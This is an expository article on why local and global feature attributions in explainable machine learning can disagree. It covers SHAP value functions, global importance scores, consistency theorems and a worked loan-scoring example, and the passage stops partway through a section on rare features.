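# Consistency between local and global feature attributions in explainable machine learning

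## Explaining one prediction and explaining a whole model

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input variable, or feature, contributed to a machine-learning model's output. A local attribution covers a single prediction, such as the rating a bank's model gave one loan applicant. A global attribution covers the model's behaviour across a population of applicants. Analysts often compute both for the same model, and the two are not always consistent.

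Suppose the bank's documentation lists income as the model's most important feature overall, but a rejected applicant's letter gives missed payments as the main reason and puts income near the bottom of the list. The two rankings can differ without any mistake or pretext, though the applicant may suspect one. Income may separate most applicants from one another, while this applicant earns roughly the average and has missed four payments. According to *LUCID* (2026), a paper on measuring importance one observation at a time, quite different local patterns can have the same population average, so the global score alone cannot show how importance varies across individuals.

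The two lists can also differ because their scores measure different things, in which case they don't necessarily contradict each other. The bank may have based the global ranking on how much accuracy the model loses without income, and the letter on how far the applicant's score is from the average. We can learn little about the model from a mismatch between these two quantities. Or the bank may have used the same method for both lists but compared the applicant with a different reference population.

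### Effect, importance, and the thing explained

A feature effect is the direction and size of the change in the prediction as a feature changes. For example, ten thousand dollars more income might raise the score by five points. Feature importance is how much a feature matters, usually without a sign. A past bankruptcy might have a very large effect, enough to reject any application that contains one, and still rank low in global importance because only one applicant in a thousand has one.

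Importance has two common meanings. A feature can be important because the predictions vary a good deal with it, or because the model makes worse errors without it. For example, a model that has picked up a chance link between repayment and the weekday of the application uses the weekday in its predictions, but this doesn't make them more accurate for new applicants. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) bases global scores for the first kind of importance on the variance of the predictions, and scores for the second on the expected loss, where loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes a similar distinction between sensitivity and predictiveness, and classes nearly all local methods under sensitivity. A bank that compares the results of one of these local methods with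 an accuracy-based global ranking is therefore comparing two kinds of importance, as well as a single prediction with the whole model.

A model's behaviour can also differ from how the world works. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the true features of a person from the inputs to the algorithm. Entering a higher income on the form changes the score only through the model. A real raise would probably change other things too, such as savings, and the model's scores may not show whether it would make the person likelier to repay. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance scores, states that these scores measure how much predictions rely on a feature under a particular way of disturbing the data, and that they do not imply a causal effect. *CAS* (2026) proposes a separate score for dividing up the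 effect of an intervention. On data from 5,099 people in a Pennsylvania bonus programme, this score ranked the features differently from SHAP, the standard local method. Neither ranking was wrong, because SHAP explained a prediction and the new score explained a causal effect.

Even a claim about prediction may concern one model or the prediction problem in general. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out that one accurate model may rely on a feature that is unimportant to another, equally accurate model. The claim that income matters to one model is therefore narrower than the claim that nobody can predict repayment well without it.

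### Local methods

The best-known local attributions use a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how players who earn something together might divide it fairly. In the machine-learning version the features are the players, and they divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction. In the form that Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use, with slightly different letters, the share of feature *j* is

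$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

*D* is the set of all *d* features. *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *j*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The value function *v* gives the model's expected prediction for this case when only some of its features are known, so the term in square brackets is what feature *j* adds once the features in *S* are known. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *j*.

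With three features, the sum for the first feature has four terms. Its contributions when it comes first and when it comes last each have weight 1/3. Its contributions when it comes after only the second feature or only the third each have weight 1/6. The contributions are averaged because they can depend on the order. If two features carry the same information, whichever comes first gets the credit, and there is no reason to prefer one order over another.

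Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions together. The shares add up to the total. Two players who always contribute the same amount receive the same share. A player who never adds anything receives nothing. Finally, if one adds two games together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. An exact calculation uses all 2^*d* subsets of *d* features, so software has to approximate the shares when there are more than about ten features.

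Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. If *f*(*x*) is the prediction for a case *x* and φ₀ is the average prediction, the SHAP values satisfy

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j .$$

A positive SHAP value means that the feature moved this prediction up from the average, and the value is in the same units as the prediction.

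LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a linear model to the complex model's outputs at points around one input, giving nearer points more weight. It takes its scores from that linear model. These scores explain how the prediction differs from the average for similar cases, whereas SHAP values, as Aas and colleagues note, explain how it differs from the average over all cases.

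*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show a local effect as a line. To draw the curve for one applicant, the analyst varies income across its range, holds every other feature at its actual value and records the prediction at each step. Repeating this for every applicant produces a bundle of curves. If the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one-feature functions, the curves all have the same shape and differ only in height.

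### What it means not to know a feature

Shapley's formula does not specify the value function. A trained model usually needs a number in every field, so someone must choose what to put in the fields outside *S*. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that although the rule is unique for a given value function, one model has many Shapley values, because value functions can use the model, the data and the context of the explanation in different ways.

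The usual solution is to fill the empty fields from background data, a reference population such as the training set, and to average the resulting predictions over many draws. A marginal value function draws the unknown features regardless of the known ones. A conditional value function draws them given the known ones. In symbols,

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{-S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

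where $x_S$ stands for the applicant's own values of the known features, $X_{-S}$ for random values of the others, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the background data. Suppose one knows only that an applicant earns $200,000. The marginal version combines that income with the savings of people picked at random, the conditional version with the savings of people who earn about as much. Much of the literature calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional one "observational"; the intervention in question is on the model's inputs, and nothing happens to the applicant.

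Janzing and colleagues give the smallest case in which the choice matters. Two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

Under the marginal value function, knowing the second feature never changes the expected prediction, so the second feature gets 0 and the first gets 1/2. Under the conditional value function, if the second feature is known to be 1, the first must also be 1, so the expected prediction rises from 1/2 to 1. The second feature therefore contributes 1/2 when it comes first in the order and 0 when it comes last. Its SHAP value is the average, 1/4, and the first feature gets the other 1/4.

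Janzing and colleagues take this as proof that the conditional version is wrong, since it credits an input that the model does not use. The marginal version also has a defect, because computing it requires running the model on a case with a 1 and a 0, which cannot occur. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they try both versions on two tasks.

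The first task used logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, to predict default on loans from the LendingClub site. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP value and reset to the population mean one after another, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The test favored that ranking because resetting one input while leaving the others alone is close to what the marginal version measures. It is still the right test for someone who wants to know which features drove this particular model's predictions.

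In the second task, the researchers took expression measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP values, because conditional values give some credit to the dropped genes. Part of that advantage comes from the Lasso. When Chen and colleagues instead used an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated features, the marginal values spread the credit too.

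### Global methods

Some global attributions are curves that show how predictions change with a feature. A partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. At each level of income, it gives the mean prediction over all applicants with their income set to that level, which is the marginal recipe again. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed that when features are strongly correlated, much of this average comes from feature combinations far outside the data, where a flexible model's predictions can't be trusted.

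Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), divides the income range into narrow intervals. For the applicants in each interval, it averages the change in predictions when income moves from the lower end to the upper end, then adds up these averages starting from the lowest interval. Plotting the mean prediction at each income level would also stay close to the data, but it would mix the effect of income with the effects of whatever tends to vary with it. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) treats both partial dependence and ALE as aggregates of local effects, which is why both can lose information when those effects differ from case to case.

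Other global attributions give each feature one importance score.

- Mean absolute SHAP is the average size of a feature's SHAP values over the population, with the signs dropped, a habit with costs of its own.
- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. Fisher and colleagues express it as a ratio, so that 2 means the loss doubles and 1 means the model does not rely on the feature.
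- Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) fits a second model without the feature and compares the errors of the two. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) writes it as the expected difference between the two losses.
- SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) uses Shapley's rule to divide the model's total predictive power, which is the reduction in expected loss compared with always predicting the average. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced it.
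- Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output instead. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) traces the value function to Art Owen in 2014: the variance of the expected output given the features in the set. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) adds that the shares are never negative and sum to one.

Permutation importance and LOCO can give different results when two features are identical. If the model uses only one of them, shuffling that feature greatly reduces the model's performance, but refitting without it has no effect because the new model can use the other. Covert and colleagues object to refitting studies because two perfectly correlated and highly predictive features would both look unimportant. That result is wrong as a measure of whether the model uses the feature, but correct as a measure of whether one could predict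 as well without it.

LOCO also has a local form. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), the paper that proposed it, measures the extra error on a single new case when the feature is left out, then takes the mean or median over cases to get the global score. In a simulation with six features, three of them irrelevant, the local intervals for the relevant features lay above zero where those features influenced the outcome, and the intervals for the irrelevant features all included zero. *Rule of Thumb* presents its own method as the first local one based on predictiveness, which is true only if LOCO is excluded because it needs refitting.

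SAGE similarly links local and global attributions. Covert and colleagues show that a feature's SAGE value is exactly the average, over all cases, of its SHAP values for the model's *loss*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of local methods, therefore includes SAGE as a boundary case that has the same axioms at the global level. The ordinary SHAP values that an applicant would see divide the prediction rather than the loss, so their average is not the SAGE value. SAGE's value function is defined using the conditional distribution of the missing features, but the sampling procedure that Covert and colleagues propose for practical use draws them from their marginal distribution.

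### Two applicants and a linear model

For a linear model one can do the SHAP calculation by hand. Let the prediction be $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, where each β is a fixed coefficient, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature *j* in the background data. Under the marginal value function every unknown feature contributes its coefficient times its mean. Learning feature *j* replaces $\beta_j\mu_j$ with $\beta_jx_j$, whatever else one already knows. All the brackets in Shapley's formula are then equal, and their weighted average is

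$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\mu_j).$$

The base value φ₀ is the average prediction, $\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j\mu_j$, as Aas and colleagues state. Lundberg and Lee give only the intercept, $\beta_0$, but then the base value and the attributions sum to the prediction only if $\sum_j\beta_j\mu_j=0$.

Now let the bank's score be 40, plus 0.5 for every thousand dollars of income, minus 8 for every missed payment, plus 1 for every year in the current job. The bank approves anyone with 60 or more. Average income is $60,000, the average number of missed payments is 0.5 and the average time in the job is six years, so the average score is 40 + 30 − 4 + 6 = 72.

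| Feature | Applicant A | SHAP value for A | Applicant B | SHAP value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 90 | 0.5 × (90 − 60) = +15 | 58 | 0.5 × (58 − 60) = −1 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −8 × (0 − 0.5) = +4 | 4 | −8 × (4 − 0.5) = −28 |
| Years in job | 4 | 1 × (4 − 6) = −2 | 7 | 1 × (7 − 6) = +1 |
| Score | 89 | 72 + 17 | 44 | 72 − 28 |

Missed payments decided the case of applicant B, who received the puzzling letter, but income ranks first globally. The global ranking uses mean absolute SHAP, which here is the size of a feature's coefficient times the feature's average distance from its mean. Suppose that distance is 20 thousand dollars for income and three years for time in the job. Suppose also that 80 per cent of applicants have no missed payments, 10 per cent have one and 10 per cent have four, which makes the average distance 0.8. The global scores are then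 10 for income, 6.4 for missed payments and 3 for years in the job. Both results use the same model, value function and background data. The model also has no interactions, so each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by eight points. The results differ because B's feature values are unusual.

Under the conditional value function, the formula holds in general only if the features are independent. Chen and colleagues use a model that adds the first feature, twice the second and three times the third, and explain its prediction for a case where each feature is 1 and each mean is 0. If the features are independent, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If the features are normally distributed with equal variance, and the second and third have a correlation of 0.8, the values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

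The choice of background data affects SHAP values even under the marginal version. If the bank compares A only with approved applicants, whose average income is $95,000, the SHAP value of A's income falls from +15 to −2.5. A's income and score are the same as before, but the high income now counts against A.

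## What it would mean for the two levels to agree

Even when the model, value function and background data are fixed, people can mean several things when they say that local and global attributions agree. They may mean that a feature's global score is the average of its local scores, that features rank in the same order at both levels, or that a feature which raises predictions overall also raises them for each person. They may also mean that a feature has no global importance exactly when it has no importance for any individual. The bank's linear model meets some of these conditions but not others.

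The usual word for such agreement is "consistency", which has two other meanings in this field. Lundberg and Lee use it for an axiom of SHAP that concerns two models at a single input and involves no global score. If a feature contributes at least as much in the new model as in the old one, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. For example, if the bank raises the weight on income from 0.5 to 0.6 points per thousand dollars, the SHAP value of applicant A's income rises from +15 to +18, which satisfies the axiom.

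In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it approaches the right value as the amount of data grows. Covert and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their SAGE estimates, provided that the missing features are drawn from the correct conditional distribution. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) corrects a bias in estimates of the average squared SHAP value and of higher powers. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, uses "consistency" in both of these senses. Neither sense has much to do with agreement between levels, because an estimator can converge on a global score that has no simple relation to the local ones.

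### Four tests on small cases

Averaging the bank's SHAP values gives zero for every feature. Income's SHAP value is 0.5 × (income − 60), so the positive values for incomes above the mean cancel the negative values for incomes below it. The same is true of nonlinear models under the conditional value function. The expected prediction given any set of features averages to the overall mean prediction, so every bracketed difference in Shapley's formula averages to zero. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) calls this average pointless for that reason. A useful global score has to average something else. The common choice, according to *$\phi$-Table* (2025), is the absolute SHAP value, which analysts then turn into a ranking.

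For the bank, that ranking puts income first (10), then missed payments (6.4) and years in the job (3). Applicant A's values have the same order, but applicant B's do not. Mismatches like B's are not rare, because everyone with no missed payments has a SHAP value of +4 for that feature, and income outranks it only for those who earn at least $8,000 more or less than the average. A global ranking can match every applicant's ranking only if all applicants have the same one.

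The feature ranked first globally may not rank first for any individual. Suppose three features have absolute SHAP values of 10, 8 and 0 for one person and 0, 8 and 10 for another. The second feature has the highest average, 8 against 5 for each of the others, but ranks second for both people. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) warns against relying on such averages when fairness is a concern, and supplements them with other summary statistics in models of census and health-survey data.

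In the bank's model, local and global effects agree in direction. Another thousand dollars of income adds half a point to anyone's score, so the curve for each applicant and the average curve both rise. The SHAP values for income still differ in sign, +15 for A and −1 for B, because A earns more than the average and B slightly less. A negative SHAP value for income therefore does not mean that more income would lower the score. With interactions, the effects themselves can differ in sign between people, and a pattern in every subgroup can even reverse in the whole population.

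Adding the applicant's postcode to the bank's model with a coefficient of zero tests whether the two levels agree on irrelevance. Under the marginal value function, the postcode's SHAP value is zero for everyone, and so is its mean absolute SHAP value. Conversely, if a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is zero, its SHAP value must be zero for practically everyone. The signed average fails this test because it is also zero for income, which the model uses. However, a model can use a feature even when all of that feature's scores are zero.

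In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) build this last kind of agreement into their definitions. They call a set of features sufficient for an input if fixing those features determines the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is redundant for that input if every sufficient set that contains it remains sufficient without it. It is globally redundant if it is redundant for every input.

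Suppose a lender approves anyone with a guarantor or collateral. If an applicant has a guarantor but no collateral, the guarantor alone guarantees approval, so collateral is redundant. If an applicant has neither, both facts are needed to guarantee rejection, so neither feature is globally redundant. The two levels agree by definition here, but one can be much harder to compute than the other. Bassan and colleagues show that in linear models, finding a smallest sufficient set of features is easy for one input but, under standard assumptions, intractable for all inputs at once. In decision trees and neural networks, the local task is harder.

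### Two conditions and a theorem

It would be confusing, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, remark, if a loan model treated age as crucial overall but as no factor in the case of any particular person. They propose two conditions to rule this out. Write $v_x(S)$ for the value of a set of features *S* in the case of person *x*, and $V(S)$ for its value over the population. Write $I_j$ for the rule that turns all these values into an importance score for feature *j*. Value consistency requires

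$$V(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[v_x(S)\bigr]\quad\text{for every set } S,$$

and importance consistency requires

$$I_j(V)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[I_j(v_x)\bigr]\quad\text{for every feature } j.$$

Together they mean that scoring each person and averaging the scores gives the same number as averaging the values and scoring once.

Harel and colleagues then turn to a global score, marginal contribution importance (MCI). Catav, Ernst and colleagues designed it in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) for scientists who want to know which genes are relevant to a disease, regardless of which genes a given model uses. Gilad-Bachrach co-wrote both papers. In MCI, the value of a set of features is its predictive power, which adding a feature can never reduce.

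Catav and colleagues object to Shapley's rule in this setting because it lowers a feature's score when the data include copies of that feature. In their example, the outcome is 1 if the first of three binary features is 1 and at least one of the other two is also 1. Shapley's rule gives the features scores of 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Adding three copies of the first feature lowers its score to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.18. If a scientist suspected one biological mechanism and so measured many proteins connected with it, each of those proteins would score lower.

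Their alternative rests on three axioms. The marginal contribution axiom sets a minimum: a feature's importance is at least what it adds to all the other features together. Under the elimination axiom, removing some features from the data can never make a remaining one more important. The reason is that some features are useful only in combination, as when the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1 (an "exclusive or"). The minimalism axiom picks the smallest scores that satisfy the other two, since otherwise one could double them all. Only one rule satisfies all three:

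$$\mathrm{MCI}_j(v)=\max_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

A feature's MCI is the most it adds to any set of features. Harel and colleagues prove that value consistency, importance consistency and the MCI axioms cannot all hold. An example with two people and two features is enough to show why.

| Known features | Value for person 1 | Value for person 2 | Average value |
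|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For person 1, either feature alone gives the full value of 1, so A adds 1 to the empty set and nothing to B. For person 2, the features have value only together, so A adds nothing to the empty set and 1 to B. A's MCI is therefore 1 for both people, and the average is 1. In the averaged game, A adds 0.5 to the empty set and 0.5 to B, so its MCI is 0.5. A makes its largest contribution to a different set for each person, so averaging the values before taking the maximum gives a lower MCI.

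Harel and colleagues' counterexample contains two arithmetic errors, but it still works when corrected. The average local scores are then 1 and 1.5, and the global scores are 0.5 and 1. The global score can never exceed the average of the local ones. This follows from a proof by Catav and colleagues that the MCI of a sum of two games is at most the sum of their MCIs.

### How much the theorem rules out

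Value consistency is a reasonable premise when the global value is an average over people, as an expected loss is. But some performance measures have no obvious value for one person. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley's rule to divide up the C-index of a model for colorectal cancer patients. The C-index is the share of pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, so a single patient has no C-index to average.

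The use of one rule at both levels need not be a separate assumption. In an appendix, Harel and colleagues allow the local and global rules to differ, but require that every local game could also be the global game of a population with one member. For that population, the local and global scores must be equal. If extra features never reduce the value for any individual, it follows that the two rules are the same.

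The MCI axioms are easier to dispute. Harel and colleagues describe a case, for another purpose, in which smokers chew more gum and doctors recommend gum for earaches. Earaches are unrelated to cancer, but a gum chewer without an earache is more likely to be a smoker, so adding earaches to a model that already includes gum improves its predictions of cancer. The marginal contribution axiom then requires earaches to have some importance. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) rejects the axiom because it gives importance to features like this, which only help to remove noise from another feature.

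Someone who accepts all the premises can still avoid the contradiction by replacing MCI with Shapley's rule. In the table, A's Shapley value is half of what it adds to the empty set plus half of what it adds to B, which is 0.5 for person 1, 0.5 for person 2 and 0.5 in the averaged game. These results agree in any example, because Shapley's rule multiplies values by fixed weights and adds them up, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. The same is true of scoring each feature by its value alone, or by the value lost when it is removed from the full set. Harel and colleagues' first theorem rules out a score that takes a maximum, which is narrower than their conclusion that scores consistent across settings are impossible.

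Passing the averaging test involves trade-offs, though. Shapley's rule passes but splits credit among duplicate features, which Catav and colleagues wanted to avoid. Scoring each feature alone also passes and is unaffected by duplicates, but it gives no credit to either feature in an exclusive or. A scientist screening genes might reasonably prefer MCI and give up the averaging property.

MCI also avoids the situation in the age example, as long as extra features never reduce the value for any individual. Each person's gains are then zero or more, so the average gain can be zero only if the gain is zero for practically everyone. In the table, A has a positive score for both people and in the population, though the amounts differ. Importance consistency does not guarantee that a feature with a global score of zero is unimportant to everyone, because positive and negative local scores can average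 to zero.

Mean absolute SHAP breaks importance consistency in much the same way as MCI. For two applicants who earn $70,000 and $50,000, the SHAP values for income are +5 and −5, so the mean absolute value is 5. If their two prediction games are averaged first, income contributes nothing and its absolute SHAP value is 0. Mean absolute SHAP is an average of local scores, but it is not the score that the same rule would give to the averaged game, and it does not divide any population total among the features.

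### Averages of a different game

SAGE and Shapley effects satisfy both conditions. *Regional Explanations* (2026) traces the difference between Shapley effects and ordinary SHAP values to their value functions, which are a variance for Shapley effects and an expected prediction for SHAP values. For a global score to be an average of local Shapley values, each person's game must use a different value function.

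For SAGE, the local game is based on the loss on one person's prediction. Because Shapley values are linear, averaging a feature's local shares across people gives its SAGE value.

In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) do the same for Shapley effects. For any subset of a person's features, they average the model's predictions over the people in the data who resemble that person on those features. The local value is the squared difference between this average and the overall mean. The average of the local values over everyone is the variance of the expected prediction given those features, which is the value function of Shapley effects. A feature's Shapley effect is therefore the average of its local shares of squared deviation.

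These shares are easy to compute for the bank if its three features are independent. An applicant's deviation from the mean score is the sum of the SHAP values. When that sum is squared, each feature is assigned its own square and half of every cross term that includes it, which equals its SHAP value times the total deviation. The total deviation is +17 for A and −28 for B.

| Feature | SHAP value for A | Share of A's squared deviation | SHAP value for B | Share of B's squared deviation |
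|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +15 | +255 | −1 | +28 |
| Missed payments | +4 | +68 | −28 | +784 |
| Years in job | −2 | −34 | +1 | −28 |
| Total | +17 | 289 | −28 | 784 |

A positive share means that the feature pushed the score in the same direction as the total. B's seven years in the job raised the score by a point, but their share is −28 because B's score was below average. The shares average to the Shapley effects, which add up to the variance of the score. If the standard deviations are 25 thousand dollars for income and four years for time in the job, these effects are about 156 for income, 93 for missed payments and 16 for years in the job. But a letter listing B's shares would be very confusing, because they are in squared points and the one feature that helped B has a minus sign.

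The loss game is even less suitable for the letter, because its attributions depend on the outcome. Suppose the bank had lent to B anyway, and B had repaid like someone with the average score, 72. Predicting the average would have been exactly right, so the missed payments made the prediction worse, and their share of the reduction in squared loss is −784. If B had repaid like someone with a score of 44, that share would be +784. The SHAP value is −28 in both cases, and it is the only one of these numbers the bank can know when it makes its decision.

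Mase and colleagues computed both kinds of score for a model that predicts survival on the *Titanic*, using data on 1,045 passengers. Sex had the largest Shapley effect, followed by ticket class and then fare. In the unsquared local values, sex lowered the predicted chance of survival and class raised it for a large group of passengers, many of them men outside the lowest class. A ranking by Shapley effects cannot show that sex and class moved the prediction in opposite directions for these passengers.

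Shapley effects also have a loss form. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) derives it by splitting the variance of the output into a part that the known features explain and a remainder:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X)\bigr)-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(f(X)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The last term is an expected squared loss measured against the model's own full prediction, whereas SAGE measures loss against the real outcome. In this form, Shapley effects pass the irrelevance test, because adding feature *j* to a set reduces the expected loss by the average squared change in the expected prediction, which is zero only if almost every change is zero. Gnasso states that the global score is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to any set of known features for almost anyone. SAGE has no such guarantee, because a feature can improve some predictions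 and worsen others. Harel and colleagues give the example of a pocket lighter, which helps predict cancer in smokers but makes predictions worse for non-smokers who carry one.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) states that the variance formula depends on squared error loss and a conditional value function. The formula can fail with a marginal value function, as when a model adds two identical features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. Under the conditional value function, the first feature alone determines the output, so it explains a variance of 1 and reduces the squared loss by 1. Under the marginal version, the expected prediction is the first feature plus 1/2. Its variance is 1/4, yet it reduces the squared loss by 3/4. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two value functions are the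 same when features are independent, so the mismatch disappears in that case. SAGE's averaging property, by contrast, still holds under marginal sampling, as long as both levels use the same value function.

### Agreement between the model and the data

Harel and colleagues prove a second theorem, about models and data. They require each feature to have the same importance for a model that predicts the outcome perfectly as it has for the data. Suppose the data contain a person's height in both centimetres and inches, and height alone determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only the centimetres and another uses only the inches. If a feature that a model ignores must have zero importance for that model, each measurement has zero importance for one of the two models. Both measurements must then have zero importance for the data, even though height determines the outcome.

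The conditional value function splits the credit equally between the two measurements, whichever one the model uses. The step that assigns zero to a feature the model ignores therefore fails under this function, so the theorem applies to marginal SHAP values.

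## What averaging local scores keeps and loses

Signed SHAP values average to zero in any model, including the bank's linear model, under both the conditional and marginal value functions, provided the background data is the same population that one averages over. A global ranking therefore averages something other than the signed values, and the information it leaves out depends on that choice.

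### Why the signed average is zero

Let $m(S)$ be the value of a feature set $S$, averaged over all applicants. Averaging Shapley's formula over applicants replaces $v$ with $m$, so each bracketed difference becomes $m(S\cup\{j\})-m(S)$. Under the conditional value function, all these differences are zero.

Under the marginal value function, individual brackets can be nonzero. Suppose a model multiplies two features that always equal each other, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean prediction is 1/2, so $m$ is 1/2 for the empty set and for both features together. For the first feature alone, $m$ is 1/4, because the calculation multiplies its actual value by an independently drawn value of the second. On average, the first feature therefore subtracts 1/4 when it comes first in the order and adds 1/4 when it comes last.

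The same cancellation happens in every model. Let $X$ be a random applicant and $X'$ an independent draw from the background data, so that

$$m(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X_S,X'_{-S})\bigr].$$

If both come from the same population, swapping them leaves the average unchanged. Taking the features in *S* from the applicant and the rest from the background therefore gives the same average as doing the opposite, so $m(S)=m(D\setminus S)$. Now let *T* contain every feature that is neither *j* nor in *S*. Then *T* with *j* added is the complement of *S*, and *T* alone is the complement of *S* with *j* added, which gives

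$$m(T\cup\{j\})-m(T)=m(S)-m(S\cup\{j\}).$$

The bracket for *T* is the negative of the bracket for *S*. The two have the same weight, because reversing any order in which *S* comes before *j* gives one in which *T* comes before *j*. The terms therefore cancel in pairs, and the sum is zero.

Comparing applicants two at a time also shows this. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that a marginal SHAP value is the average of the values computed with each member of the background data as the only reference. A's income contributes 0.5 × (90 − 58) = +16 points when B is the reference, and B's income contributes −16 when A is the reference. The population average includes both comparisons for every pair.

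If the bank uses approved applicants, whose average income is $95,000, as background data, the average SHAP value of income over all applicants is 0.5 × (60 − 95) = −17.5. This value is negative because applicants overall earn less on average than approved applicants, even though more income still raises every score. The average SHAP values of all the features add up to the mean prediction for all applicants minus the mean prediction for approved applicants.

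Software can create a smaller mismatch of this kind. Unless the user supplies background data, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify divides the dataset into at most 12 clusters and computes one background row from each, according to AWS's *Analysis Configuration Files*. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that compressing the background data by clustering changes the value function, and therefore the SHAP values to be estimated. A small nonzero signed average may therefore come from the compression.

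### Size without direction

Averaging absolute values keeps positive and negative SHAP values from cancelling. Because the two balance, each contributes half of the mean absolute value. Income's global score of 10 includes 5 points from applicants who earn more than the average and 5 from those who earn less. But a reader who sees 10 for income and 6.4 for missed payments cannot tell that higher income raises scores and more missed payments lower them.

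Printing a plus or minus sign next to each feature could fix this in the bank's model. But other features have no overall direction. *$\phi$-Table* proves this with a model that adds a multiple of one feature's square to a multiple of another feature. For example, suppose the model is $9x_1^2 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The SHAP values of $x_1$ are +3, −6 and +3, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 4, against 1 for $x_2$. But the best linear fit to the predictions gives $x_1$ a slope of zero, because its high and low values raise the prediction equally.

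*$\phi$-Table* addresses this loss by selecting the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fitting a linear model to the black-box model's predictions. The resulting table lists each feature's importance, linear coefficient and confidence interval. It also reports how closely the linear model reproduces the predictions and how much the coefficients change under resampling. High importance with a coefficient near zero suggests a curved relationship or an interaction. The paper acknowledges that the confidence intervals do not account for using SHAP to choose the features. Each coefficient is also a population average, so opposite effects in two groups can cancel out.

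A plot of all the local values keeps more information than their average does. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) proposed the beeswarm plot, which has a row for each feature and a dot in that row for each person. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the person's value of the feature is high or low. In the bank's plot, the dots for high incomes would be on the right and the dots for many missed payments on the left. Each dot is still a total, so a feature's own effect and its interactions with other features may partly cancel within it.

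### A rare feature and a common one

Mean absolute SHAP also combines the size of an effect with how common it is. Suppose a linear model includes a yes-or-no feature with coefficient *c*, and a share *p* of the population has it. The feature's mean is *p*, so its SHAP value is *c*(1 − *p*) for people who have it and −*cp* for everyone else. If *c* is positive, the mean absolute value is

$$p\cdot c(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot cp=2cp(1-p).$$

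The score uses the absolute value of a negative coefficient. The two terms are equal, so half of the score comes from people who lack the feature.

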